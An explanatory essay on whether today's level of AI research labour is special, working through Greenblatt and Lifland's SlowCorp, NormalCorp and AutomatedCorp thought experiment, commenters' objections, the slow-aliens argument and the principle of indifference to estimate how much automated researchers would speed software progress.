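# Judging whether today's AI research labour is at a special level

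## What the question is and the terms it needs

AI companies improve their systems with two main resources: people who think up and build changes, and computer chips used to test them. AI systems already do some of the people's work. OpenAI has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. If such systems arrive, a laboratory could have thousands of times more research labour but no more chips. One forecaster expects its AI to improve twice as fast from then on, while another expects thirty times as fast.

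Serious estimates of how much extra labour would speed up AI research differ widely. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note, uses economists' estimates of how well workers can substitute for machinery to calculate how fast AI research could go if labour grew without limit. The maximum is 2 times today's pace at one value in the range and 32 times at another. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, ask how a million AI researchers, each better than the best human, would affect the pace of progress, and say that the experts "disagree wildly".

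In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare three imaginary companies. They argue that if much slower researchers would achieve far less, much faster ones should achieve far more, unless today's level of labour happens to be special. Greenblatt's best guess is that the fastest company would move at about 20 times the normal pace. Most of the dispute is about whether today's level is special.

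### Labour, compute and software progress

*Research labour* is the thinking and engineering that goes into improving AI. Toner and her co-authors divide it between the two main jobs at AI companies. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas to use chips on. Research engineers write the code, monitor experiments, fix bugs and build datasets. The amount of labour depends on how many people (or AI systems) do this work, how fast they work and how good they are.

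*Parallel labour* is how many researchers work at once, and *serial labour* is how long or how fast each one works. A hundred researchers working for a year and 5,200 working for a week put in the same number of hours, but only the smaller group can use February's results to design an experiment in March. Ho and Whitfill argue that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not produce unlimited progress in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries have to come in sequence. Quality is even harder to count, and they note that there is very little data on whether one researcher who is twice as smart is worth two ordinary ones.

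*Experiment compute* is the computing power that researchers use to test ideas, as distinct from the power that trains the final model or serves users. They need it because small trials can mislead. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho, cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. Small trials can also hide a method's value. Training a model to reason step by step would plausibly have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2, yet it matters a great deal in large ones. Researchers are therefore interested in *near-frontier experiments*, whose size is a sizeable fraction of the largest current training run. If each experiment takes 1% of a laboratory's compute, as in Forethought's example, the laboratory can run at most a hundred at a time, regardless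 of how many researchers it has.

*Software progress* is improvement in AI from better algorithms, data and methods, with computing power held fixed. Ho measures it by the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability. His best guess is that this requirement falls about tenfold, or one *order of magnitude*, each year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. He prefers "software progress" to the more common "algorithmic progress" because much of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms.

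The *speed-up* is how many times faster software progress becomes after a stated change in research labour. At Ho's central rate, software gains tenfold in a year, so a speed-up of 2 would deliver that gain in six months and a speed-up of 30 in about twelve days. These rates apply just after the change, and extending them over a long period soon gives impossible results. A full year at thirty times the pace would cut the compute needed for training by thirty orders of magnitude. Greenblatt imagines an automated researcher that took roughly 10²⁸ operations to train, so training its equivalent a year later would take a hundredth of one operation. A forecaster who expects a thirtyfold speed-up must therefore separately estimate how long it will last.

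The speed-up also differs from the number of researchers and from the share of code that AI writes. Suppose it takes ten days to get from an idea to its result, with four spent writing code, three waiting for experiments and three deciding what to try. An AI system that writes all the code instantly cuts the ten days to six. AI's share of the code is now 100%, but the speed-up is 10/6, or about 1.7. Once one part of a process is fast, the remaining parts determine most of the total time, a principle that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. A researcher at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe can therefore say, without contradiction, that AI models do in 30 minutes, on well-chosen tasks, what would have taken him hours, while his laboratory as a whole moves only a little faster.

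### The privileged point

A restaurant kitchen has one oven, which can bake twenty trays in an evening, and five cooks, who can each prepare four. With only one cook, the kitchen would produce four trays. With fifty, it would still produce twenty, because the oven is full. Five cooks is a *privileged point*, meaning a level of labour, relative to the other input, at which having less would reduce output a lot but having more would increase it little.

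*Saturation* is the condition in which extra labour adds almost nothing because another input limits output. The kitchen becomes saturated at five cooks and is still saturated at fifty. But at fifty it is past the privileged point, since half the cooks could leave and it would still produce as many trays.

That difference matters for the argument from slower researchers. Someone who thinks a flood of labour would gain little can consistently hold either of two views. One is that a large loss of labour would barely slow research either, as in the kitchen with fifty cooks. The other is that AI research is now at the point where the oven has just filled up, so that more labour would add little but a large loss would still hurt. Greenblatt and Lifland see no good reason to believe in such a coincidence, though they grant that there must be some limit to what labour can achieve.

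Real production rarely has such an abrupt limit. Idle cooks could plan the trays better or put cold dishes on the menu. Researchers with spare time could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and catch bugs before a run starts. Economists describe such trade-offs with a *production function*, here a formula that gives the rate of research progress from the amounts of labour and compute. A common version includes a *substitution parameter*, ρ (rho), which measures how well labour can replace compute. When ρ is below zero, fixed compute limits how much extra labour can speed up research. The ceilings of 2 and 32 come from ρ = −1 and ρ = −0.2, assuming labour and compute have equal weight in the formula.

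Research can have a ceiling on its pace without being close to saturation. If unlimited labour could multiply today's pace by at most 32, today's laboratories are far below the ceiling and extra labour would still speed up research considerably, whereas a maximum of 2 would leave little room. A forecast therefore depends more on how far research is below the ceiling than on whether a ceiling exists.

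### Saturation and the threshold for a feedback loop

People who argue about automated research often confuse two questions. The first is about saturation, meaning how much faster research would go at a given moment if labour increased and compute stayed the same. The second is about what happens afterwards, as better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who then improve the software again, while the easy discoveries run out. *Returns to research*, written r, measures which of these two effects is stronger. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles, so r is 1 if efficiency doubles and 2 if it quadruples.

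Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) measures progress in papers in a worked example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling needs 6 papers and the one after that 18. The doublings then take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. Suppose instead that each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, so 2, then 3, then 4.5. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1.1 months. In the idealised arithmetic, infinitely many doublings would fit within eight months, though physical limits would intervene long before that.

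In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before it. At r = 1 that factor is 1, so every doubling takes the same time. The feedback loop makes each doubling shorter than the last if r is above 1, while doublings get longer if r is below 1.

A large speed-up can happen even when the loop cannot sustain itself. Suppose r stays at 0.7, which is below the threshold, and labour is far from saturation. Suppose also that software efficiency doubles every month when AI first takes over the research, compared with roughly every six months in Forethought's estimate for early 2025. Each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, so progress slows from the start, but efficiency still grows about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

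Two papers from 2026 also distinguish the pace of progress from whether it is self-sustaining. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate, with a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be strengthening. This result concerns the threshold and is compatible with a one-off speed-up by a factor of 2 or 30. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that progress can be rapid without a self-amplifying loop, and that a loop can pass the threshold before anyone sees an acceleration.

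The two questions are connected in one way. If labour is saturated, more or better AI researchers add nothing, so the loop breaks. This is true whatever value of r the historical record suggests, because labour and compute grew together over the years it covers. Ho and Whitfill make this point. They also consider a milder case, in which extra labour always helps somewhat and there is no ceiling, and find that holding compute fixed still cuts their estimates of r by a factor of three, to below 1. Strong evidence of saturation would therefore settle the question about the loop, at least while compute stays fixed, but evidence that r is below 1 would not show whether labour is saturated.

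### Outside view and inside view

Suppose an office plans to move its payroll to new software. The manager lists the steps, estimates how long each will take, and adds up the times to get four months. This is called taking the *inside view*, which means forecasting from how this case works. A colleague takes the *outside view*, forecasting from how similar cases turned out, by looking up ten earlier moves at similar firms. Eight overran, and a typical one took nine months.

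The ten earlier moves are the colleague's *reference class*, the set of cases she judges similar. A *base rate* is how often, or how strongly, an outcome occurred in that class, here eight overruns in ten. The method is attractive because she can use it without knowing why the projects ran late. But she has to defend her choice of class, since ten firms of a very different size might have given her another base rate.

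Taking an inside view of AI research means tracing how a laboratory uses its researchers' hours and its chips to find where delays arise. Taking an outside view means examining how other research communities fared when their labour grew or shrank. Greenblatt and Lifland do not see how anyone would do the inside analysis reliably, and they object that the outside view's reference class leaves out how much compute researchers have.

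### A test for each method

Any of these methods can produce a number, but the number is evidence about saturation only if the method would give a different result when labour is saturated than when it is not.

An inspector visits two neighbouring kitchens on an ordinary evening. One has one oven and the other has two, and in each she counts five cooks and twenty trays. Her counts are accurate, but she can't use them to tell the kitchens apart. If each owner hires a sixth cook for one night, the kitchen with one oven still makes twenty trays and the kitchen with two makes twenty-four.

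Probability theory gives the same idea a compact form. For any piece of evidence E,

odds of saturation after E = odds before E × P(E if labour is saturated) / P(E if it is not).

When the two probabilities are equal, the fraction is 1 and the evidence gives no reason to change one's opinion. A high share of AI-written code gives a fraction close to 1, because one would expect it both in a laboratory limited by computing power and in one that isn't.

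Much of the available evidence may be compatible with both fast progress and a plateau. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported significant disagreement over what measurements of AI's research abilities imply, and helped to run a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) to find out where they disagree. Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants on either side could reconcile contrary data with their view. Someone who expects fast progress can attribute AI's failure on a task to poor tooling that will soon improve, while someone who expects a plateau can say that the tasks AI has mastered were unusually easy to specify and check.

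Ho and Whitfill suggest testing whether research labour is saturated by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each discovers. If labour is saturated, results should rise nearly in step with the budget, and otherwise much less. The obstacle is cost, because testing ideas at the scale of the largest models requires the chips for a frontier training run, and few organisations have them.

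## Comparing a slower and a faster research company

In 2025, Greenblatt and Lifland described a thought experiment about three AI companies with the same total compute but very different amounts of research labour, and asked how fast each would make software progress. Unlike the trial that Ho and Whitfill propose, it doesn't require the chips for a frontier training run. Ryan Greenblatt, the main author, made the numerical guesses.

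### The three companies

The companies' compute comes from H100s, Nvidia chips that AI companies use to train and run their models. One H100 running for a year supplies one H100-year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stands for | NormalCorp with fewer, much slower staff and no stars | A future frontier AI company | A future company whose AI systems do all the research |
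| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at the median of frontier AI companies | Like today's frontier companies after rapid hiring | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |
| Total labour | 16 researcher-years | 4,000 researcher-years | 10 million researcher-years |

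The bottom row is staff multiplied by working time, with a year rounded to fifty weeks. Total labour rises 250-fold from SlowCorp to NormalCorp and 2,500-fold from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp.

The working times represent how fast each company's researchers think. All three companies have 10 million chips running at the usual rate for the same calendar year. SlowCorp's staff think so slowly that they get only a week's work done in that time, while AutomatedCorp's AI researchers get through fifty years of work. To SlowCorp's staff, the year's computing therefore seems to come from 500 million chips running for a week, while to AutomatedCorp's researchers it seems to come from 200,000 chips running for fifty years. By Greenblatt's estimate, OpenAI had 1.5 to 3 times the computing power of those 200,000 chips when he wrote.

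The companies also differ in talent. NormalCorp has a core of about 300 experienced people and perhaps a fifth of the thousand best in the world, but most of its staff are typical tech employees hired over a few years with high salaries. Everyone at SlowCorp is at the median, so it has no stronger or weaker staff, though the lack of weaker staff should matter less. Everyone at AutomatedCorp is world-class.

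AutomatedCorp's numbers are close to those in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI development, and to Greenblatt's own estimate. Only part of the fiftyfold speed comes from faster thinking. Working around the clock accounts for a factor of three, and better coordination accounts for some of the remaining factor of about seventeen. The first AI researchers might be fewer and slower than AutomatedCorp's if they need a lot of computing power to think well. AutomatedCorp therefore represents a time somewhat after full automation begins, when AI researchers cost less to run.

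### From a slowdown to a speed-up

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year, or roughly five weeks, to match everything that SlowCorp achieves. SlowCorp is then at least ten times slower. He infers that AutomatedCorp should be at least about ten times faster than NormalCorp, and his best guess is around twenty. The inference has three premises:

1. With the same total compute, SlowCorp would make software progress at most about a tenth as fast as NormalCorp.
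2. Labour increases at least as much, in proportion, from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp as from SlowCorp to NormalCorp.
3. Equal proportional increases in labour speed up research by about the same factor at both levels, because NormalCorp's level is not special.
4. Therefore AutomatedCorp would make software progress at least about ten times as fast as NormalCorp.

Premise 1 is an intuition about how research works, which readers can check against their own. Premise 2 is mostly arithmetic, though it requires some care about coordination and talent. Premise 3 is that today's laboratories are not at a privileged point. Greenblatt and Lifland defend it by imagining slow aliens in SlowCorp's position who could ask the same question about themselves.

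Conversely, someone who thinks SlowCorp would barely fall behind should expect AutomatedCorp to gain little, and the thought experiment doesn't make that view unreasonable. Expecting a large slowdown but only a small speed-up is awkward, because it requires today's research labour to be at a special level. The size of the slowdown can't rule that out, since a laboratory at such a level would slow down just as much as one that could still speed up a lot.

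A speed-up of 20 seems less extravagant when seen as the result of fifty years of work. In those fifty years, AutomatedCorp's researchers would make as much progress as NormalCorp would in twenty, or only 0.4 NormalCorp years for each year of thinking. That is a modest rate for a staff fifty times larger and much better, although they have only a fiftieth of the chips. A forecaster who expects a speed-up of 2 has to believe that 200,000 of the best researchers, working for fifty years, would get no further than NormalCorp's 4,000 get in two. Sceptics can argue equally well that, with compute fixed, a speed-up of 20 means making each advance with a twentieth of the experiment compute, and they can reasonably doubt that thinking harder would save so much.

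If the speed-up exceeds 20, Greenblatt thinks it would be somewhat hard for diminishing returns to keep the following year's overall AI progress below three ordinary years' worth. He assumes that the speed-up happens before 2032 and that the company pushes ahead at full speed. In a reply to a commenter, he says a speed-up above 15 would make a software intelligence explosion (a self-sustaining feedback loop) look likely. An objection that reduces the estimate from 20 to 8 could therefore change the forecast, even though 8 is still a very large speed-up.

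### Making a fair comparison

People who disagree about automated research may have different increases in labour in mind, so it helps to state the increase first. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), for example, describes a company that replaces each employee with 30 copies that have the same skills and think 30 times faster, a 900-fold increase. Someone could guess 7 for that company and 10 for AutomatedCorp while holding the same view of how research works.

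Total compute has to stay the same, and AutomatedCorp, unlike the other companies, must use some of it to run its researchers. Greenblatt assumes that each researcher needs about ten H100s, so all 200,000 would occupy 2 million of the company's 10 million chips, leaving 8 million for everything else. Even if research slowed in exact proportion to the lost compute, a speed-up of 20 would fall only to 16.

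The companies should also start with the same software. By the time AI can do all the research, many experiments will need little compute because of better algorithms. Greenblatt suggests that training a model about as capable as GPT-4 might then take 15,000 H100-hours, or roughly a week on 100 chips. With 10 million H100-years, a company could train nearly six million such models. If AutomatedCorp alone had these algorithms, part of its lead would come from software rather than labour.

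The different working times create another distortion. If we take the comparison literally, AutomatedCorp could spend five of its fifty years training one model on 50,000 chips. A real company would have to do the same training in a tenth of a calendar year on 2.5 million chips, which is possible only if the work can be divided efficiently among that many chips. SlowCorp is at a disadvantage because it must spread a week's work over 500 million chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange data, so ten times as many chips will not usually finish in a tenth of the time.

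Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore both effects. For readers who find that hard, Greenblatt suggests imagining instead that every company has 10 million chips, but SlowCorp's are fifty times faster than an H100 and AutomatedCorp's are fifty times slower. Each company's total compute is unchanged, and none gains or loses from having to divide up its training runs.

Finally, it is best to write down the slowdown before thinking about the speed-up. Otherwise, someone who already believes that automation would only double the pace of research may unconsciously lower their estimate of SlowCorp's slowdown to match, and an enthusiast may raise theirs. A forecaster who has written down a tenfold slowdown and then guesses a twofold speed-up has to explain the gap.

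### Where the two jumps differ

#### Coordination

Large teams waste effort because people duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's decisions. This waste grows with the size of the staff, so going from 4,000 to 200,000 researchers should bring less benefit per added researcher than going from 800 to 4,000.

Greenblatt and Lifland allow for this by making the changes in staff unequal. SlowCorp has a fifth as many staff as NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has fifty times as many. Economists often describe coordination losses with an exponent. If the exponent is 0.7, five times the staff produce 5^0.7, or about 3.1, times as much parallel labour. If it drops to 0.3 above 4,000 staff, fifty times the staff produce 50^0.3, or about 3.2, times as much. Parallel labour then grows by almost the same factor from SlowCorp to NormalCorp as from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp, and each step also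 includes a fiftyfold change in speed.

We can calculate how much the estimate depends on that 0.3. Multiplying staff (after coordination losses) by speed gives SlowCorp about 154 times less labour than NormalCorp. If this makes SlowCorp ten times slower, premise 3 holds, and differences in talent don't matter, AutomatedCorp's speed-up depends on the exponent as follows.

| Exponent above 4,000 staff | Fifty times the staff count as | Speed-up |
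|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | about 6 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | about 10 |
| 0.4 | 4.8 | about 12 |
| 0.7 | 15.5 | about 21 |

With an exponent of 0, the additional 196,000 researchers contribute nothing, but AutomatedCorp still moves about six times as fast as NormalCorp because everyone thinks faster. Coordination losses alone therefore can't explain why someone would expect a tenfold slowdown but only a twofold speed-up. They do affect whether a speed-up of 10 or 20 times is more plausible. In a comment under *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, one reader accepts the model but considers 10 more likely than 20, arguing that a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights fifty times over. Greenblatt replies that AutomatedCorp's researchers are also faster and more capable. Even with an exponent of 0.4, which he describes as around the harshest penalty he has heard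 of, fifty times the staff would increase speed about fivefold.

He adds that AI systems might coordinate much better than people do. That is plausible, but the fiftyfold speed already includes some benefit from better coordination, so also raising the exponent for this reason risks counting that benefit twice.

#### Start-up costs

People need time to get going on a project because they have to read the code, work out what colleagues have tried and remember where they left off. If this takes two days, it uses up a large part of a one-week project and hardly any of a one-year project. SlowCorp could then look slow because its week is so short, while NormalCorp has no comparable handicap when compared with AutomatedCorp.

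Greenblatt suggests correcting for start-up time by giving SlowCorp two weeks with the same total compute. If someone thinks SlowCorp would be ten times slower with one week but only seven times slower with two, the number to carry over to AutomatedCorp is 7, because the extra week only covers the start-up. He also points out that fifty continuous years may be worth more than fifty separate years, since people who stay on one problem for decades switch tasks less and adapt to it. But given how people work in practice, he expects the difference between a week and a year to matter more, which on balance lowers the estimate.

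Some of the handicap comes only from how the story presents slow thinking. A researcher who thought fifty times more slowly and had spent a long career on AI would not have to learn the code from scratch every January.

#### The best researchers

SlowCorp loses all its above-median people. If a few hundred exceptional researchers supply most of NormalCorp's good ideas, that loss alone could account for much of the tenfold slowdown. AutomatedCorp raises everyone else to about the level of NormalCorp's best researchers, but it has nobody much better than them. Having 200,000 researchers at that level may therefore speed up progress much less than losing the original few hundred would slow it down.

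Greenblatt describes a more symmetrical version, in which SlowCorp's researchers each get worse by the gap between a company's best few people and its median. Its stars become average and its average researchers become poor. AutomatedCorp's researchers all improve by the same amount, so its stars become far better than any human. He chose not to use this version because it is harder to imagine, and because he expects early automation to look more like many AI researchers who match the best humans than like a few who far surpass them.

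That second reason leaves the asymmetry in place for forecasting. The symmetrical version would justify the same factor in both directions, but only for a company with superhuman researchers. A forecaster who has AIs of top human quality in mind should reduce the estimate by the part of SlowCorp's slowdown that comes from losing its stars. To find that part, the forecaster could imagine SlowCorp with NormalCorp's mix of talent, guess its slowdown again, and compare the two guesses. Forethought's version avoids the problem by leaving skills unchanged.

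#### Copies that think alike

A team of people with different backgrounds will try different approaches, but two hundred thousand copies of one AI system might share the same blind spots. The copies could then do worse as a group than a group of humans, even if each one matched the best human researcher. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that the company has solved this problem. This simplifies the comparison, but it isn't evidence that a real company would solve it.

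One commenter doubts that AI agents would explore well or notice when they were stuck in one way of looking at a problem, and thinks that reframing a question is the hard part of research. Greenblatt answers that such objections reject the premise that the AIs are as good as the best human researchers. He adds that human organisations have the same problems, and that AI systems may handle them better because their work is easier to reproduce and they would be willing to experiment on their own methods. He concedes that the first AIs to automate all of research could still be less flexible than people and worse at noticing patterns, but make up for it with speed and knowledge.

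If the commenter is right, AutomatedCorp as described would still move at 10 or 20 times the normal pace, but the company that actually comes to exist would be weaker. How much weaker depends on how long the AIs' shortcomings last, which Greenblatt treats as a separate question about how hard it would be to remove them through further research.

### A company that grew up slow

The premise that SlowCorp would be ten times slower has a more serious problem. Each researcher has 625,000 H100s at SlowCorp, 2,500 at NormalCorp and 1 at AutomatedCorp. A commenter asks what anyone would do with 625,000 chips. For lack of a better idea, every researcher might keep testing different settings on the largest training runs. The company also couldn't train a model in the normal way, because that takes longer than a week.

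The commenter's explanation is that AI researchers have developed their methods for the compute each of them has today and can't change those methods immediately. Compute for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, but the field had many years to adapt. SlowCorp gets 250 times as much compute per researcher all at once.

If researchers had always been this slow and scarce, they would have organised the work differently. The commenter imagines training runs spread over so many chips that they finish in a day. Companies would have invested far more in software that tests settings and analyses the results automatically. Methods that let a model think for longer before it answers would have arrived one or two years earlier, because they turn spare computing power into better results. The commenter thinks a SlowCorp from that world would still be slower than today's companies,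 but "drastically faster" than one that suddenly had to use today's methods.

SlowCorp is therefore slowed both by having less labour and by having methods that don't fit its circumstances. AutomatedCorp has a corresponding advantage in labour but not in methods, because a sudden change leaves it with unsuitable methods too. It can fix them fairly easily, with 200,000 researchers and fifty years to work on it. Only the part of SlowCorp's slowdown that comes from having less labour is evidence about AutomatedCorp's speed-up.

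Suppose a forecaster guesses that SlowCorp would be ten times slower, then attributes a factor of 2.5 to unsuitable methods. That leaves a factor of 4 for the lack of labour. Using the same calculation as in the table on coordination, AutomatedCorp's speed-up is then about 4 with an exponent of 0.3 and about 6 with 0.7, whereas under the original guess it would be 10 and 21. The corrected speed-ups would still be dramatic, but they are well below the 15 at which Greenblatt considers a software intelligence explosion likely.

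The 2.5 is only an illustration, and nobody has a good way to estimate the real figure. The commenter tries to picture the adapted SlowCorp and gives up, writing "who even knows what that world looks like". This uncertainty weakens the argument more than a known discount would. The thought experiment is attractive because people feel they can judge what 800 ordinary researchers would achieve in a week, but they have much less sense of how AI research would have developed over decades in a different world.

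Greenblatt and Lifland partly address this by telling readers to ignore any trouble SlowCorp has in spreading its work over more chips, so the training run that doesn't fit into a week shouldn't count against it. But their instructions don't include the automated tools and different research habits that a slow world would have developed. A fair reading of premise 1 has to include them, which makes the tenfold guess much less secure.

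### Four hours a year

Another commenter keeps the amounts of labour and compute the same but changes when the researchers work. Every company now has fifty years and 200,000 H100s. SlowCorp's 800 researchers work one four-hour session a year, NormalCorp's 4,000 work forty hours a week for one month of each year, and AutomatedCorp's 200,000 work continuously.

The total working hours are nearly the same as before. Fifty sessions of four hours come to 200 hours, compared with 168 in a week of continuous work. NormalCorp's fifty months come to about 8,700 hours, which is almost exactly a year of continuous work. But SlowCorp's chips can now run for a year between sessions, so its researchers set up long experiments in one session and collect the results in the next.

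The commenter thinks this SlowCorp would achieve a lot more than the original, but still a lot less than AutomatedCorp. They prefer the new version because all the companies' chips now have the same amount of time to run. The original SlowCorp seemed hopeless largely because of the limits on moving data between so many chips. Greenblatt replies that readers should ignore those limits. The commenter agrees but says they can't, and adds that one would also have to imagine SlowCorp collecting data from websites and receiving equipment fifty times faster. Greenblatt doubts that such things matter much over a single year, although he is less sure about collecting data from the web.

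The estimate depends on the ratio between the companies. NormalCorp may also benefit from the new arrangement, since its longest experiments now have fifty years to run instead of one. SlowCorp probably benefits more, because a week was too short for ordinary training. This reduces both the slowdown and the speed-up that one may infer from it.

The new version is also flawed, because people forget. If researchers need an hour to remember what they were doing a year ago, SlowCorp loses a quarter of each session, while NormalCorp loses less than 1% of its month. The problem of start-up time returns in a worse form and again exaggerates the slowdown. To remove it, one has to imagine researchers who freeze between sessions and resume mid-thought.

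The answer should in principle be the same in every version, because the week with 500 million chips, the week with 10 million magically fast chips and the annual four-hour sessions all contain about the same amount of thinking and computing. If someone's guess drops from tenfold in one version to fourfold in another, part of the guess must come from the details of the story. Trying several versions gives a forecaster at least a rough idea of how much to trust the number, and reporting a range of 4 to 10 is more honest than reporting only the tenfold figure.

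In the version with annual sessions, the companies have the same chips but differ in how much thinking goes into each experiment, so one has to estimate how much the extra thinking helps. One commenter asks how much studying the results of earlier tests improves the value of the next ones. Another suspects that the returns to thinking longer about an experiment's design diminish sharply, and that researchers develop their judgement about which ideas to try mostly by running experiments. If so, AutomatedCorp's researchers would have plenty of time to think but few results to learn from relative to that time.

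The consequences of this suspicion depend on where the returns to more thinking fall off. If more thinking adds little at any level, SlowCorp with its four-hour sessions would do almost as well as NormalCorp, and premise 1 would be false. Greenblatt and Lifland's reasoning would then predict a small speed-up. If more thinking helps a great deal up to NormalCorp's level and very little beyond it, premise 1 is true and premise 3 is false. Today's laboratories would then be at a special level. A forecaster who holds this view needs evidence that the returns fall off there and not at a level ten or a thousand times higher.

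## What follows if we do not know how fast we are

Greenblatt and Lifland argue that a forecaster who can't say where the returns to more thinking fall off shouldn't assume they fall off at today's level. They make the case by imagining a species that thinks more slowly than ours.

### The slow aliens

The aliens think fifty times more slowly than people do, and their AI researchers and engineers are only as good as the median ones at our companies. They have about as much computing power as we do. Their whole AI industry is therefore roughly in SlowCorp's position.

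An alien forecaster wants to know what would happen if AI systems took over the research. Greenblatt and Lifland point out that she could invent the same three companies. Her NormalCorp employs aliens, while her AutomatedCorp employs researchers about as fast and as good as the people at our NormalCorp. She might decide that chips already set the pace of research and that faster researchers would gain little. If Greenblatt is right that SlowCorp would be ten times slower, she is badly wrong, and we could be making the same mistake about ourselves. The argument has four steps:

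1. The aliens can ask about their companies exactly what we ask about ours.
2. Automation would take them roughly from SlowCorp's level to NormalCorp's, so they would gain whatever SlowCorp lacks.
3. Humans could have turned out to be slower or worse at AI research, relative to their computing power. In advance, SlowCorp's position was as plausible for us as NormalCorp's.
4. If we can't tell which position we are in, we should expect about the same multiplier from the jump above us as from the jump below us.

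We can use the aliens to test any argument that today's level is special, even if they don't exist. If they could make the same argument with equal confidence and be misled by it, we shouldn't trust it either. For example, the argument that our researchers are talented and their chips are always busy fails this test, because the aliens could say the same.

Greenblatt and Lifland accept that the returns to more thinking must run out at some point. In the extreme case, researchers would have done all the useful theoretical work and would know the best experiments to run before running any of them, so thinking more would gain them nothing.

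Because there is a limit, the aliens argument can't be right for everyone. Imagine a series of species with the same chips, each with 2,500 times as much research labour as the one before. Every species expects to gain as much from the next jump as it did from the last. Most of them are right, but a species just below the limit is wrong and couldn't tell that from the argument.

### Why base rates can't locate us

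Greenblatt and Lifland use the aliens to argue that data from other research fields can't show how close we are to saturation. Suppose a forecaster collects twenty fields that doubled their staff and finds that output typically rose by half. The aliens could look up the same fields and find the same rise, even if they are far from saturation and we are close to it. Only an analysis of how AI research works, or an experiment that varies the labour, could show that returns fall off at our level.

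This is right about our position, but base rates from other research fields may still indicate how much labour it usually takes to reach saturation, even though they can't show how much of that distance AI research has already covered. Similarly, a hiker in thick cloud who knows that the local hills average 900 metres doesn't know how far she is from the top, but she could make a good guess if she also had an altimeter.

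Choosing cases more carefully would also weaken Greenblatt and Lifland's objection, which applies to reference classes that ignore the amount of compute. The aliens have very few researchers per chip, so they should look for fields in which a few people share a lot of equipment. We should look for fields with more people per piece of equipment. The two searches could then produce different base rates, and the difference would be informative.

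### Being indifferent about one's position

The last step of the aliens argument relies on the *principle of indifference*, which the economist John Maynard Keynes named in 1921. In Norton's version (*Ignorance and Indifference*, 2008), we should believe equally in several outcomes if we have no grounds for preferring any of them. For a die, this means a probability of 1/6 for each face.

The principle is harder to apply to quantities, as an old puzzle about wine and water shows. A glass holds a mixture of the two, and we know only that the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2. If every ratio in that range is equally likely, there is a 1/3 chance that the glass holds more wine than water. But the ratio of wine to water is also between 1/2 and 2, and if every value of this second ratio is equally likely, the chance is 2/3. The same ignorance therefore leads to two contradictory probabilities.

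The same problem arises with research labour, on a larger scale. Suppose saturation begins at some unknown multiple of today's labour, and we want the chance that it begins before AutomatedCorp's level, which is 2,500 times NormalCorp's. If every multiple from one to a trillion is equally likely, the chance is about one in 400 million. If we instead treat today's labour as an unknown fraction of the saturating amount, with every fraction from zero to one equally likely, the chance is 99.96%.

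The second answer follows from a well-known argument about our place in the universe. The astrophysicist Gott (1993) reasons in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* that few places are special and many are not, so an observer is probably in an ordinary one. He applies the same idea to time. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, retells how Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. If he visited at a random moment in the Wall's life, there was a 50% chance that the visit fell in the middle half, which would leave the Wall between 2⅔ and 24 more years. The Wall came down 20 years after his visit.

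Gott's general rule is that something will last for at least another Y times its present age with probability 1/(1 + Y). If we replace age with labour, the chance that saturation lies at or beyond 2,500 times today's level is 1/2,500. Gott and Greenblatt both start by assuming that we are not special, yet Gott's rule would make it almost certain that AutomatedCorp reaches saturation.

The two arguments differ in what they treat as random. Gott treats an observer as arriving at a random moment between a thing's beginning and its end, which is reasonable for a tourist who happens to pass a wall. But no similar process sets a species' research labour at random between zero and the saturating amount. Greenblatt and Lifland assume only that a much slower species was as plausible in advance as ours. The natural extension is to give each order of magnitude the same probability.

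On that scale, the result doesn't depend on whether we measure labour in hours or years, or on which way round we write a ratio. Norton finds that a scale of this kind treats wine and water alike, although other scales do too. But the scale doesn't fix the two ends of the range, so a forecaster who spreads belief evenly has to choose them.

### An example with invented ranges

Suppose, as an illustration rather than an estimate, that saturation is equally likely to begin anywhere in the twelve orders of magnitude above today's labour. AutomatedCorp multiplies labour by 2,500, or 3.4 orders of magnitude, so the chance that saturation begins within that jump is 3.4/12, or about 28%. If the range is only six orders of magnitude, the chance is about 57%.

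Research could still speed up a lot before it reached saturation. Suppose that the full jump in labour would speed research up tenfold if saturation never occurred, that each equal proportional increase in labour multiplies the speed of research by the same factor until saturation, and that extra labour brings no further speed-up afterwards. Saturation would then have to begin within about the first tenfold increase in labour to keep the total speed-up below twofold.

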